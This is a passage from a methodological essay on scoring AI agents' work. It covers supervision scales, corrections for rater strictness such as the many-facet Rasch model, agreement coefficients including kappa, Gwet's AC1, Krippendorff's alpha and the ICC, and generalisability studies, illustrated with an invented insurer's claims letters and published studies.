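A quality scale keeps that detail but leaves more room for differences in severity. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for a recruitment firm. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings on a checklist covering nine areas. The two main reviewers largely agreed on whether the video froze or the sound went out of sync. One scored conversational delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than the other, because they disagreed about how long a pause is too long. Differences in severity were large for judgments of degree and close to zero for whether an event occurred. The insurer could therefore replace "How clear is the letter?" with "Does the letter give the reason for the decision?"

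Medical educators often use a third kind of scale, called an entrustment scale, which records how much supervision the work needed. One common version runs from "I had to do" at level 1 to "I did not need to be there" at level 5. The scale is appealing because supervisors already make this judgment every day. *Can I leave the theatre?* (Weller, Misur and colleagues, 2014) analysed 338 assessments of trainee anaesthetists and found that entrustment scores were much more reliable than conventional ones and less affected by leniency. *Making robust assessments of specialist trainees' workplace performance* (Weller, Castanelli and colleagues, 2017) analysed 7,808 more and found that nine assessments per trainee were enough for a reliability above 0.8, once each score was adjusted for the supervision that the case would normally require.

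Results were less encouraging in *Teaching and assessing intra-operative consultations in competency-based medical education*, where average ratings of pathology trainees ranged from 4.41 to 4.89 out of 5 and differences between trainees accounted for only 5% of the variation. Yet supervisors answered no 23% of the time to the form's question about whether the trainee was ready to work independently. Scores may cluster at the top because everyone is excellent or because the raters are lenient, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

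An entrustment scale also assumes that the supervisor knows when to step in. The insurer's manager, who does not know that policies exclude slow leaks, would report that those drafts needed no supervision. It is safer to ask a non-expert supervisor what they did. The insurer's scale could run from 1 ("I wrote the letter myself") through 2 ("I changed the decision"), 3 ("I corrected a fact or a sum") and 4 ("I changed only the wording") to 5 ("I sent it unchanged"). The firm can check the answers by comparing each draft with the letter that went out. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) has a similar scale, from work in which an agent has no meaningful role to work it can complete alone, but uses it to classify types of task, not to score finished work.

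### Separate questions and written standards

Correctness, rule-following and presentation need separate ratings because they can move in opposite directions. After an April update to the interviewing agent, its scores for conversation structure rose by 0.37 standard deviations, but the share of interviews with a critical failure also rose, by 4.7 percentage points. Zhang and Esposito do not claim that the update caused either change, because they had only two batches of interviews from before it and two from after. The combined index rose by 0.20, so anyone looking only at the index would have seen an improvement.

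A rater's severity can also differ from question to question. The reviewer who was stricter on the combined index reported fewer critical failures than the other reviewer. Adding a fixed bonus to all of a strict rater's scores would therefore correct some ratings and distort others.

Even a detailed form should keep one overall rating. When the recruitment firm tried a test version of the interviewing agent, the average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 within weeks, while the nine checklist scores barely moved. Almost all the scores came from one reviewer, so a change of reviewers does not explain the fall. The reviewer had evidently noticed a problem that the checklist did not cover.

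Each score also needs a written description. Without one, a supervisor may give a 4 to a letter with a misspelt name while a colleague gives it a 2, and the gap will recur whenever they score the same drafts. Descriptions work best when they refer to facts. OpenAI's instructions for rating summaries of news articles, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reproduce, cap the accuracy score at 5 out of 7 if the summary contains even a small detail that is not in the article. A description such as "satisfactory knowledge", by contrast, leaves each rater to decide what is satisfactory.

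### What training changes

*Do entrustment scales make a difference in the inter-rater reliability* (Eltayar, Aref and colleagues, 2022) examined training and scales together in an orthopaedic department in Alexandria. In an online session, sixteen staff discussed their existing practice of marking by personal judgment and heard a lecture on entrustment scales. They also scored written scenarios with the entrustment scale, with descriptions of performance, and with no guide. In one scenario, a trainee fixing a broken thigh bone understood sterile technique but needed direction on positioning the patient and choosing the implant.

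The researchers then compared marks from a trauma course before and after the training. The table includes Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that approaches 1 when two sets of marks rise and fall together.

| Assessment | Marks compared | Correlation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient consultation, entrustment scale | Two occasions, one assessor each | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Practical procedure, entrustment scale | Two occasions, one assessor each | 0.95 | 0.74 |
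| Operation, entrustment scale | Two occasions, one assessor each | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Case discussion, written descriptions | Two assessors | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Case discussion, personal judgment, before training | Two assessors | 0.40 | 0.27 |

Eltayar and colleagues conclude that entrustment scales gave the best agreement between raters, but the evidence is weaker than the ordering of the three methods suggests. The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that the researchers did not assign anyone at random. The marks before training came from 32 learners in 2018 and 2019, and the later ones from 33 learners on a redesigned course in 2020 and 2021. The entrustment rows compare different occasions, while the case-discussion rows compare two assessors on the same occasion. Only the case discussions allow a comparison before and after training, and their written descriptions were introduced at the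 same time as the training. The alphas are also lower than the other published figures imply. For the untrained assessors, the reported spread and correlation should give an alpha of about 0.57, not 0.27. The order of the three methods is the same on either measure.

Neither measure captures the difference in average marks. Before training, one set of case-discussion marks averaged 69% and the other 85%. With training and written descriptions, the averages were 58% and 84%. Assessors now agreed more about which learners were stronger, but not about how high a mark good work deserved. More generally, Yeates and McCray (2024) report in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* that neither new marksheets nor rater training has greatly reduced differences between medical examiners.

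Training supervisors is still worth an afternoon. They can score a dozen drafts separately, compare their reasons, and then score another dozen to see whether their ratings are closer. Someone who knows insurance claims should lead the session, because a trainer who overlooks the slow-leak exclusion would teach everyone else to overlook it, and their ratings would agree more even though they were all missing the same error.

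### Hiding the agent and recording the rater

Supervisors should not know which agent produced a draft, because the name alone can change the score. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 556 people saw literary passages by Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, with correct labels, false labels or none. The labels produced a bias of 13.7 percentage points. According to *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. A firm can detect this bias by showing all supervisors the same drafts but naming the agent to only half of them.

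Hiding an agent's identity from raters means removing other clues as well as its name. *K-Bench* (2026), which tested scientific agents with AI judges, gave folders coded names, removed mentions of companies and models from the text, and withheld the cost per token, which can reveal the vendor. It could not hide writing style. A manager who has read hundreds of letters from the old claims agent may quickly tell which letters come from the new one, so the scores may still reflect a preference for the familiar.

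The record of each score must include the rater's identity, the agent's version, the type of claim, and the dates of the work and of the rating. In a typical batch, half of the interview recordings waited about a week or more for a score, so a fall in ratings on the day of an update may reflect work done before it. The record should also include the difficulty of the case. *Pre-clerkship EPA assessments*, a study of how medical raters reach entrustment judgments, found that features of the patient influenced those judgments, and it recommends describing the patient and the setting alongside the score.

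If ratings are recorded without the raters' names, a change of staff looks like a change in the agent. A stricter reviewer joined the recruitment firm's scheme on 21 May. Between 9 May and 10 August, the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations, but the average adjusted for reviewer strictness rose by 0.48. Over the whole period, the raw scores were flat, at 0.002 standard deviations per month, while the adjusted scores improved by 0.102 per month. Scores from the one reviewer who was present throughout, which needed no adjustment, improved by 0.124 per month.

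### When each supervisor scores only their own team's work

Zhang and Esposito could make this adjustment because both reviewers scored recordings from the same fortnights. Few workplaces arrange their scoring that way. Suppose Ana supervises window claims and Ben supervises water claims, and the agent's drafts average 4.4 from Ana and 3.8 from Ben. (All figures for Ana, Ben and their colleague Carla are invented.) The agent may be worse at water claims, or Ben may be stricter. Ten thousand more scores would make the estimate of the 0.6 gap more precise but would not explain it. Statisticians call this design nested, because each rater scores work from only one team.

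Even if average ratings are equal, the raters may differ in strictness. Yeates and McCray point out that a school with able students and strict examiners can produce the same marks as one with weaker students and lenient examiners. This is plausible because examiners seem to judge students against the standard they usually see.

The remedy is to have two supervisors score some of the same drafts. In the table, Ana and Ben both score one batch of 20 drafts, and Ben and Carla, who supervises fire claims, both score another.

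| Drafts | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average on Ana's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window claims | 4.4 | – | – | 4.4 |
| Shared by Ana and Ben | 4.3 | 3.7 | – | 4.3 |
| Water claims | – | 3.8 | – | 4.4 |
| Shared by Ben and Carla | – | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Fire claims | – | – | 3.9 | 4.1 |

Ben scores the same drafts 0.6 lower than Ana does, so his 3.8 for water claims corresponds to a 4.4 from her. Carla scores 0.4 higher than Ben, so we can infer that she scores 0.2 lower than Ana, even though Ana and Carla never scored the same draft. The agent appeared weakest on water claims in the raw averages, but after correction it appears weakest on fire claims.

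These corrections are uncertain. If the difference between two supervisors' scores has a standard deviation of 0.8 across drafts, the gap between Ana and Ben, estimated from 20 shared drafts, has a standard error of 0.8/√20, or about 0.18. Carla's gap from Ana combines two such comparisons, so its standard error is about 0.25. Ben's correction of 0.6 is well above its standard error, but Carla's correction of 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

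Correcting for a difference that is mostly chance can make scores worse. Yeates and McCray simulated medical exams in which separate groups of examiners at two schools also scored a few shared videos. When the schools did not differ in average strictness and the examiners' scores contained the usual amount of random error, correction did anything from reducing the error by 6% to increasing it by 42%. It removed more, up to 41%, only when the researchers cut the random error to a fraction of its usual size, which real exams could hardly achieve. When the schools differed by 20% of the scale, correction removed up to 71% of the error. Yeates and McCray suggest keeping the original scores if the difference is 5% to 10% and considering correction if it is 10% to 20%. On a scale from 1 to 5, Ben's gap from Ana is 15% of the range and Carla's is 5%, so following this guide would probably mean correcting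 Ben's scores and leaving Carla's alone, with fire claims still lowest.

The same method has worked on a real exam. Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023), in *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, filmed volunteer students at each of 16 stations and invited all the examiners, who worked in eight separate groups, to score four videos from their own station. The examiners completed 242 of the 512 requested scores. The estimated difference between the strictest and most lenient groups was 6.9% of the maximum score. Adjusting for such differences moved 26.9% of the 126 students by at least a tenth of the ranking but changed only one student's pass or fail result. Examiners' strictness therefore affected the ranking much more than it affected who passed, though the reverse could happen in an exam where many candidates score close to the pass mark.

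If every rater scores everything, differences in strictness cancel out without any correction. Four raters in *Too Late to Prune* (2026) gave average scores ranging from 3.05 to 5.36, but each scored all 148 submissions, so no team gained from a lenient rater. Few offices can do this. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater the same across all batches. The firm should choose the shared drafts at random, because drafts that a supervisor passes to a colleague for a second opinion are likely to be unusually difficult.

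### The many-facet Rasch model

With three supervisors, the corrections fit in a table. With 15 raters, several questions and patchy overlap, analysts usually estimate everything at once with the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989. It extends a model from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the student's ability and the difficulty of the question. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use this version:

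log(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ

Pₙᵢⱼₖ is the probability that rater *j* gives piece of work *n* the score *k* on question *i*. The left side is the logarithm of the ratio of this probability to the probability of the score one lower. It rises with θₙ, the quality of the work. It falls with δᵢ, the difficulty of getting a good score on question *i*, and with ρⱼ, the rater's severity. The last term, τⱼₖ, is rater *j*'s threshold between the two scores. A rater with central tendency gives the lowest score only to terrible work and the highest only to superb work, so their thresholds lie far apart.

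Suppose a letter has a quality of 1.5, the question has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0. For a rater of severity 0, the right side equals 1, so a 4 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 3. For a rater of severity 1, the right side equals 0, so the two scores are equally likely. An analyst starts from the scores and estimates the qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that best account for them. Unlike a fixed bonus, the model accounts for the fact that even the most lenient rater cannot give more than 5.

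Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI had collected for research published in 2020. The ratings covered summaries that 19 systems produced from 639 news articles. Two of the systems were baselines, one consisting of summaries written by people and the other of the first three sentences of each article. Fifteen trained raters gave 6,312 ratings, scoring coherence, factual accuracy, coverage of the important content and overall quality from 1 to 7.

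At least two raters scored each of 371 summaries. Their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy. Most raters gave many 7s, which lowers kappa even when people often agree. In the model's estimates, raters 2, 6 and 8 were generally lenient, and raters 4, 10 and 12 were generally severe. Rater 10 also had a strong tendency to give scores near the middle of the scale.

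The correction changed the ranking. On raw averages, T5 ranked first among the AI models, a model trained on human-written summaries second, and one trained with human feedback third. A simpler statistical model with no terms for raters moved the human-feedback model up to second. When the analysis accounted for the raters, two human-feedback models ranked first and second, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. Rater 10 had contributed to the scores of the larger of these two models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish argue that harsh and central raters had made good systems look weak.

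That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they handled, so a constant difference in strictness should largely have cancelled out, as it did in *Too Late to Prune*. Part of the change came from the simpler model, which did not adjust for raters. The researchers also had to fit the model separately for each system, because they could not estimate a version that included all 19. Analyzing one system by itself can show which of its raters were harsher than the others, but not whether its raters as a group were harsher than another system's. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. The results show that the choice of the best system depended on how the analyst treated the ratings, but nobody has checked the new ranking against a better measure of the summaries.

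### Errors that remain after correction

The correction assumes that each rater's severity is stable. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), standard models usually treat a rater's severity as the same for every subject and unaffected by the order of the ratings. This was only roughly true of the two interview reviewers. The same reviewer was stricter in all nine batches they shared, but the gap varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations. That is steady enough to correct a trend over months, but not to decide whether a particular batch was good enough.

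No such model can correct an error that all raters share. If an analyst adds 1 to the quality θ of every draft and 1 to the severity ρ of every rater, θ − ρ stays the same and the model fits the scores equally well. The analyst can therefore estimate raters' severity only relative to one another. For the same reason, if all the supervisors gradually become more lenient together, the agent appears to improve.

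The correction can distort the scores of the one rater who is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that two managers give 5s to all 100 water claims, and a third, who knows about the slow-leak exclusion, gives 1s to the 20 claims that breach it and 5s to the rest. The third manager's average is 4.2, and a simple correction would treat the 0.8 difference as severity and raise that manager's scores to match the others. Rater 10 in the summarising study might have been careless or unusually attentive, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Before correcting for an outlier, a firm should read some of the disputed work and ask the rater for reasons.

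Using a claims assessor's scores as the standard would correct the average but not the individual scores. If the assessor's scores also averaged 4.2, the firm could subtract 0.8 from every score by the two lenient managers. All 100 drafts would then score 4.2, including the 20 for claims that the firm should not have paid. If slow leaks made up 40 of the next 100 claims, the assessor's average would fall to 3.4, while the managers' corrected average would stay at 4.2.

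## Measuring how far supervisors agree

Correcting for strictness makes supervisors' averages comparable, but two supervisors with the same average can still reject different drafts. A customer may get a wrong letter only because of which supervisor reviewed the draft. Inter-rater agreement is how closely different people's scores for the same work match. Statisticians calculate it in several ways, and the choice of method can change the conclusion. On two coefficients where 1 means perfect agreement, one set of 100 paired verdicts gives 0.29 on the first and 0.91 on the second.

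### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two supervisors separately pass or fail the same 100 drafts by the insurer's agent. (All figures about the insurer in this section are invented.) They both pass 90 drafts and both fail 2. Each also fails 4 drafts that the other passes. Their percentage agreement is 92%.

This figure is easy to explain and suits any question with a fixed set of answers, but it includes agreement that would arise by chance. Each supervisor passes 94% of the drafts. If they gave verdicts at random at that rate, without reading the drafts, they would both pass 88.36% of them (0.94 × 0.94) and both fail 0.36% (0.06 × 0.06), so they would agree on 88.72%.

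Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, is the share of the remaining agreement that the raters achieve:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. For the two supervisors it is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or 0.29. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative one means less.

Now suppose the supervisors review a much worse agent. They both pass 46 drafts and both fail 46, and again each fails 4 that the other passes. They still agree on 92%, but each now passes half the drafts, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.42 / 0.50, or 0.84. The supervisors disagree on eight drafts in both cases, yet kappa is almost three times as high for the worse agent.

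### Why a competent agent lowers kappa

When supervisors pass nearly every draft, they would agree on most drafts by chance, so a few disagreements remove most of the agreement they could show beyond chance. Imagine two supervisors whose skill never changes. Each passes 98% of good drafts and fails 90% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. The last column gives the chance that when one fails a draft, the other does too.

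| Good drafts | Same verdict | Kappa | Agreement on fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 98% | 96% | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 96% | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Kappa dropped from 0.79 to 0.27 because the agent changed. The supervisors are as skilled as before, though a manager who saw the drop might send both for retraining. The drop does mean that a single fail is now much weaker evidence that a draft is bad. When 20 drafts in 100 are bad, each supervisor fails 18 of them and only one or two good ones, so most fails are correct and the other supervisor usually agrees. When one draft in 100 is bad, about two thirds of the fails are false alarms, which the other supervisor seldom shares.

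Kappa can fall to zero when one supervisor passes everything, because observed and chance agreement are then equal whatever the other supervisor does. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators checked the mostly correct output of an AI pipeline, and kappa was 0.000 on some subsets where one annotator had given the same answer every time. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), in which raters graded AI models on usability, reports kappas of 0.00 for two attributes, although the raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for the first and all 14 for the second. The formula gives the first zero if one rater gave every model the same grade. It can't give the second, because with perfect agreement kappa is 1, or undefined (zero divided by zero) if every grade is identical. A reported kappa of zero may therefore be a software convention, so the counts are worth checking before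 drawing any conclusion from it.

*AgentStripes*, a scheme for grading how well developers have engineered an agent, contains a similar case. Naik and colleagues had three language-model judges rate each project from 0 to 3 on 40 capabilities. On one of these, "Instructions owned and explicit", 75 of the 76 ratings were 2 and one was 1. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, had to be 0.00 because the single different rating had no match anywhere, so it created exactly as much disagreement as it would if all 76 ratings were shuffled at random.

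Two other capabilities show that a low alpha may or may not reflect disagreement about which projects to hold back. The scheme holds a project back if its rating on certain capabilities falls below a threshold. For "Runnable", 74 of 80 ratings were 2 and alpha was 0.50, but no rating fell below the threshold, so every judge reached the same decision. For "Failures surfaced", alpha was 0.22 and the judges also disagreed about which projects fell short, with agreement of only 0.25. The judges were all language models from one family, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic but do not indicate how well people would agree.

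### Gwet's AC1 and its weakness

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 that keeps kappa's formula but replaces the chance term. For pass/fail verdicts, the new term is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of drafts that the supervisors pass. It never exceeds 0.5, and it shrinks as one verdict becomes more common than the other. For the two supervisors who each pass 94%, the term is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.1128. AC1 is then (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128), or 0.91. For the worse agent, where each supervisor passes half the drafts, AC1 and kappa are both 0.84.

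Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, favour AC1 because kappa can be low even when raters clearly agree. But AC1 can be high even when raters have not read the work. If two supervisors each rejected 6% of drafts at random, they would agree on 88.72% of them. Kappa would be 0 and AC1 would be 0.87, only slightly below the 0.91 for the supervisors who did read the drafts. AC1 also rises from 0.90 to 0.96 down the table above, as the supervisors' fail ratings become less trustworthy. AC1 for "Failures surfaced" was 0.92.

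### What to report for pass/fail verdicts

The best remedy is to publish the four counts: 90 joint passes, 2 joint fails, 4 fails by the first supervisor alone and 4 by the second alone. Readers can then calculate any agreement coefficient. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, suggest reporting at least two measures, which should lead to the same conclusion. When they conflict, as they do here with a low kappa and a high AC1, it is usually because one verdict is much more common than the other.

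A firm thinking of ending the check should also report agreement on passes and fails separately. When one of these supervisors passes a draft, the other does too 96% of the time (90 of 94). When one fails a draft, the other does too only 33% of the time (2 of 6). The second figure matters more, because the supervisors are there to stop bad letters, but it rests on very few cases. Ten drafts got a fail from at least one supervisor, and two of those got a fail from both. In the long run, the share of such drafts that both supervisors fail could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

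Scoring hundreds more drafts from a good agent would add few failures. Instead, an assessor could plant errors in a batch until perhaps half the drafts are bad, and the firm could have both supervisors score it. The firm should report that batch separately, because kappa will be higher there simply because failures are common, and planted errors may be easier to spot than the agent's own.

### Scores with more than two levels

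On a five-point scale, ordinary kappa treats scores of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as scores of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily, usually by the square of the difference. Suppose two supervisors each use the five scores equally often and agree on 60 of 100 drafts. Ordinary kappa is 0.50 however far apart their scores are on the other 40. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.90 if those scores all differ by one point and 0.60 if they all differ by two. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, the raters' disagreements about ease of access were all between levels 2 and 3, and weighted kappa was 0.91.

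Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and any type of scale:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected if the same ratings fell on the drafts at random. The analyst chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. For the 100 pass/fail verdicts alpha is 0.29, the same as kappa. Its great practical advantage is that it needs no complete table, so it suits an office where each draft reaches whichever two or three supervisors are free.

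However, alpha leaves out any rating that has no second rating to compare it with, which can hide an important disagreement. Naik and colleagues compared panels that had mostly seen different evidence about the same projects. Alpha was 0.81 for the items that both panels had rated, yet the panels agreed on the projects' overall levels no more often than chance would predict. They often differed over whether an item could be rated at all, and alpha fell to 0.63 when the researchers counted "not assessed" as an answer. If the insurer lets supervisors answer "cannot tell", it should count that answer too.

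The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the drafts. In the version for absolute agreement,

ICC = *V*(drafts) / [*V*(drafts) + *V*(supervisors) + *V*(remainder)],

where *V* stands for variance. A second version, for consistency, leaves out the supervisors' term and so ignores differences in strictness. Suppose drafts vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 and one supervisor scores every draft exactly 0.6 below a colleague. The consistency ICC is 1, because they rank the drafts identically. The agreement ICC is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.18), or 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, since a gap between them reveals a systematic difference between raters.

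Anyone reporting an ICC must also state whether it describes one supervisor's score or an average of several. The average is more reliable, so quoting its ICC is misleading if a single supervisor will decide each case. To interpret the ICC, readers also need to know, as Geijer and colleagues point out, whether the same raters scored everything and whether those raters represent a larger pool or only themselves.

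| Measure | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any fixed set of answers | High by luck when one answer dominates |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, pass/fail or unordered categories | Falls when one answer dominates |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered scores | Depends on the chosen weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, any scale, gaps in the data | Falls like kappa, and ignores skipped items |
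| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more raters, categories | Can be high for raters who answer at random |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, two or more raters | Falls when the work is all of similar quality |

### How far experts agree about AI

Experts do not agree closely on what agents can do. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), 52 researchers and practitioners who build AI agents rated how far current systems could automate 844 work tasks, such as analysing a loan applicant's finances. Alpha was 0.54, meaning the experts disagreed about half as much as random ratings would. When they rated how much human involvement each task would need, alpha was 0.51.

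These experts read a one-sentence description of each task and never saw an agent's work, so some of their disagreement may come from imagining different versions of the task. But the researchers also obtained extra reviews to keep the ratings of each task close together, which may have made agreement look higher than it would be between two independent opinions. The figures are therefore most relevant when a firm asks specialists in advance which work to hand over, and two specialists might well give it different lists.

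Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, asked experts to score finished work. Six models produced 21 research plans for one assignment, predicting from public genetic data which lung cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. Some of the plans came from an agent with access to a package of research procedures. Two experts scored every plan from 1 to 7 without knowing how it had been produced. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for absolute agreement on overall quality was −0.15 for a single expert and −0.36 for the average of the two.

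An estimated share of variation can be negative, even though the true share can't, when two scores for the same plan differ more than the plans differ from one another. The experts' scores differed by an average of only 0.67 of a point on a seven-point scale, but the plans were also very similar, averaging 5.50 with the package and 5.11 without it. The gap between the experts was larger than the 0.39 difference between those averages, so the study could not establish whether the package helped.

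Four reviewers with some biomedical knowledge but no expertise in the subject also scored the plans, with two reviewers per plan. Their ICC was 0.45 for how risky a plan seemed, but only 0.11 for its quality and 0.03 for its workflow. The researchers had to use a different type of ICC for these reviewers, so the values do not show that they agreed better than the experts. For one model, Kimi K2.6, these reviewers scored the plans made with the package 1.68 points higher, while the experts saw no difference. That comparison involves only three plans.

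The study is too small to show how well medical experts agree in general. Geijer and colleagues cite advice to use an ICC with at least three raters and 30 varied items, but this study had only two experts and 21 plans for a single assignment. The researchers also work for the company behind the package, though they call their results exploratory and point out the poor agreement themselves.

### How far supervisors agree about employees

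Supervisors have been rating people for much longer than they have been rating agents. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) combined 224 independent samples, in nearly all of which two supervisors had rated the same employees. The table gives the average correlation between supervisors' ratings of overall job performance.

| Purpose of the ratings | Coefficients | Observed | Corrected |
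|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 201 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Administrative decisions, such as promotion or pay | 18 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All | 219 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The corrected figures account for employers often having dismissed or never hired the weakest workers. The workers who remain are more alike, which lowers the correlation, just as a consistently good agent lowers kappa. All these figures are correlations, so they ignore differences in how strict supervisors are and are not comparable with kappas.

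Scores that decide what an agent may do are administrative ratings, so the effect of a rating's purpose matters for agents. Salgado and Moscoso cite evidence that supervisors are more lenient when a rating has consequences, partly because they want to motivate staff and stay on good terms with them. A supervisor has less reason to spare an agent's feelings, but may have other motives for leniency, such as wanting to stop checking its work.

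The size of the effect is uncertain because the administrative average comes from only 18 coefficients and a few large samples dominate it. When every sample counts equally, the gap narrows to 0.55 for administrative ratings and 0.64 for research ratings. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, found a similarly small gap, 0.60 in ordinary use and 0.67 for research. They included only the 22 samples in which both raters directly supervised the employee, and argue that including other pairs, such as a direct supervisor and a more senior leader, made earlier averages too low.

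Researchers also dispute how closely supervisors agree overall. For years they used a reliability of 0.52, from an earlier meta-analysis in which one study supplied about three quarters of the people. Critics questioned that figure, and some proposed 0.80. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) estimated 0.65 from 132 samples, using a method that stops large samples from dominating the result. It found 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other staff, and advises against using any single average for all jobs.

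The same earlier meta-analysis found that supervisors' ratings agreed far more with their own ratings from another time (0.81) than with a colleague's (0.52). Supervisors evidently have settled but differing views of what good performance is. If an insurer had its manager score the same drafts twice, the two sets of scores would therefore probably be similar, but the insurer would learn little about whether another manager would agree.

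None of these averages is a target for agreement when supervisors rate agents. An employee's rating sums up months of work, and two supervisors may have seen different parts of it. The insurer can give two supervisors the same draft and file, which removes one source of disagreement. But it may ask them to distinguish between drafts by a single agent, which probably differ less than employees do.

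### Where the cut-offs come from

Many evaluators judge a coefficient by a fixed threshold, but the thresholds differ between coefficients, so a value of 0.70 can be called substantial, low or moderate. For kappa, Landis and Koch in 1977 called values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged the bands were arbitrary. For alpha, Krippendorff suggested thresholds of 0.667 and 0.8. *Inter-rater reliability assessment for the new-born screening quality assurance* follows these and calls anything between 0.67 and 0.80 low. For the ICC, *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* attributes to Koo and Li a scheme that calls values from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate.

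Changing the coefficient can also change the label for the same data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of raters diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial". A vendor could therefore report a more impressive figure by choosing AC1. Geijer and colleagues consider it inappropriate to apply those labels to AC1.

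A threshold also doesn't account for sampling error. With 100 drafts, the 95% confidence interval around the two supervisors' kappa of 0.29 runs from about −0.07 to 0.65, which overlaps five of Landis and Koch's six bands, from "poor" to "substantial".

*AgentStripes* directly tests the 0.667 rule. The rule marked 10 of the 40 capabilities as unreliable, including "Runnable", which it penalised for being uniform even though the judges had made identical decisions on it. Naik and colleagues found that removing the unreliable capabilities from the rules that hold projects back changed the levels of 5 of the 30 projects, while removing only those on which the judges disagreed about shortfalls changed 2.

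A threshold makes more sense if it is based on how much error the insurer can tolerate. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, took 300 time measurements that three experts had made from videos, and simulated 4,900 evaluators with various amounts of systematic and random error. They could then see how much error went with each level of agreement in that task. The insurer could do the same with drafts whose faults an assessor has already recorded. It would decide what share of bad letters it could accept, work out how accurate its supervisors would have to be, and calculate how far such supervisors would agree on its own mix of claims.

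### Agreeing on the wrong answer

When a question has one right answer and two people disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The two supervisors gave different verdicts on 8 of the 100 drafts, so at least 8 of their 200 verdicts, or 4%, were mistaken. The counts set no upper limit on the number of mistakes, because kappa would still be 0.29 if some of the 90 drafts that both supervisors passed had wrongly approved payments for slow leaks.

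*Move Fast and Mend Things* had its annotators settle their differences by consensus, then used the agreed answers as a gold standard for judging models. Discussion can correct the answers on which annotators differed, but any mistake that both made goes into the standard unexamined.

The insurer can detect some shared biases by changing how it presents the work. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of AI judges that favour whichever of two answers they see first. Two such judges will agree with each other, but each will reverse its verdict if the answers are swapped. The insurer could also swap the order when supervisors compare drafts from two agents side by side. This would not help with the slow leaks, which supervisors would miss in either order.

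## Separating the agent's share of a score from the task's and the supervisor's

Two supervisors can give every draft the same score and still mislead the insurer about its agents. If all the drafts were for broken windows, the scores would be weak evidence of how the agents handle burnt-out kitchens. Agreement coefficients compare people who scored the same work, so they can't show how much a result depends on which work the firm chose. A G-study, the part of generalisability theory that divides the variation in scores among its sources, can show this. The amount due to each source or combination of sources is called a variance component.

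### A G-study step by step

The analyst first chooses the object of measurement, which is whatever the firm wants to draw a conclusion about. Statistical software doesn't determine this choice. aiEvalR's *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, a guide to a package for evaluating AI systems, uses the task as the object in its worked example, so differences between models count as error. An insurer choosing between agents needs to make the agent the object instead and treat differences between tasks as unwanted variation.

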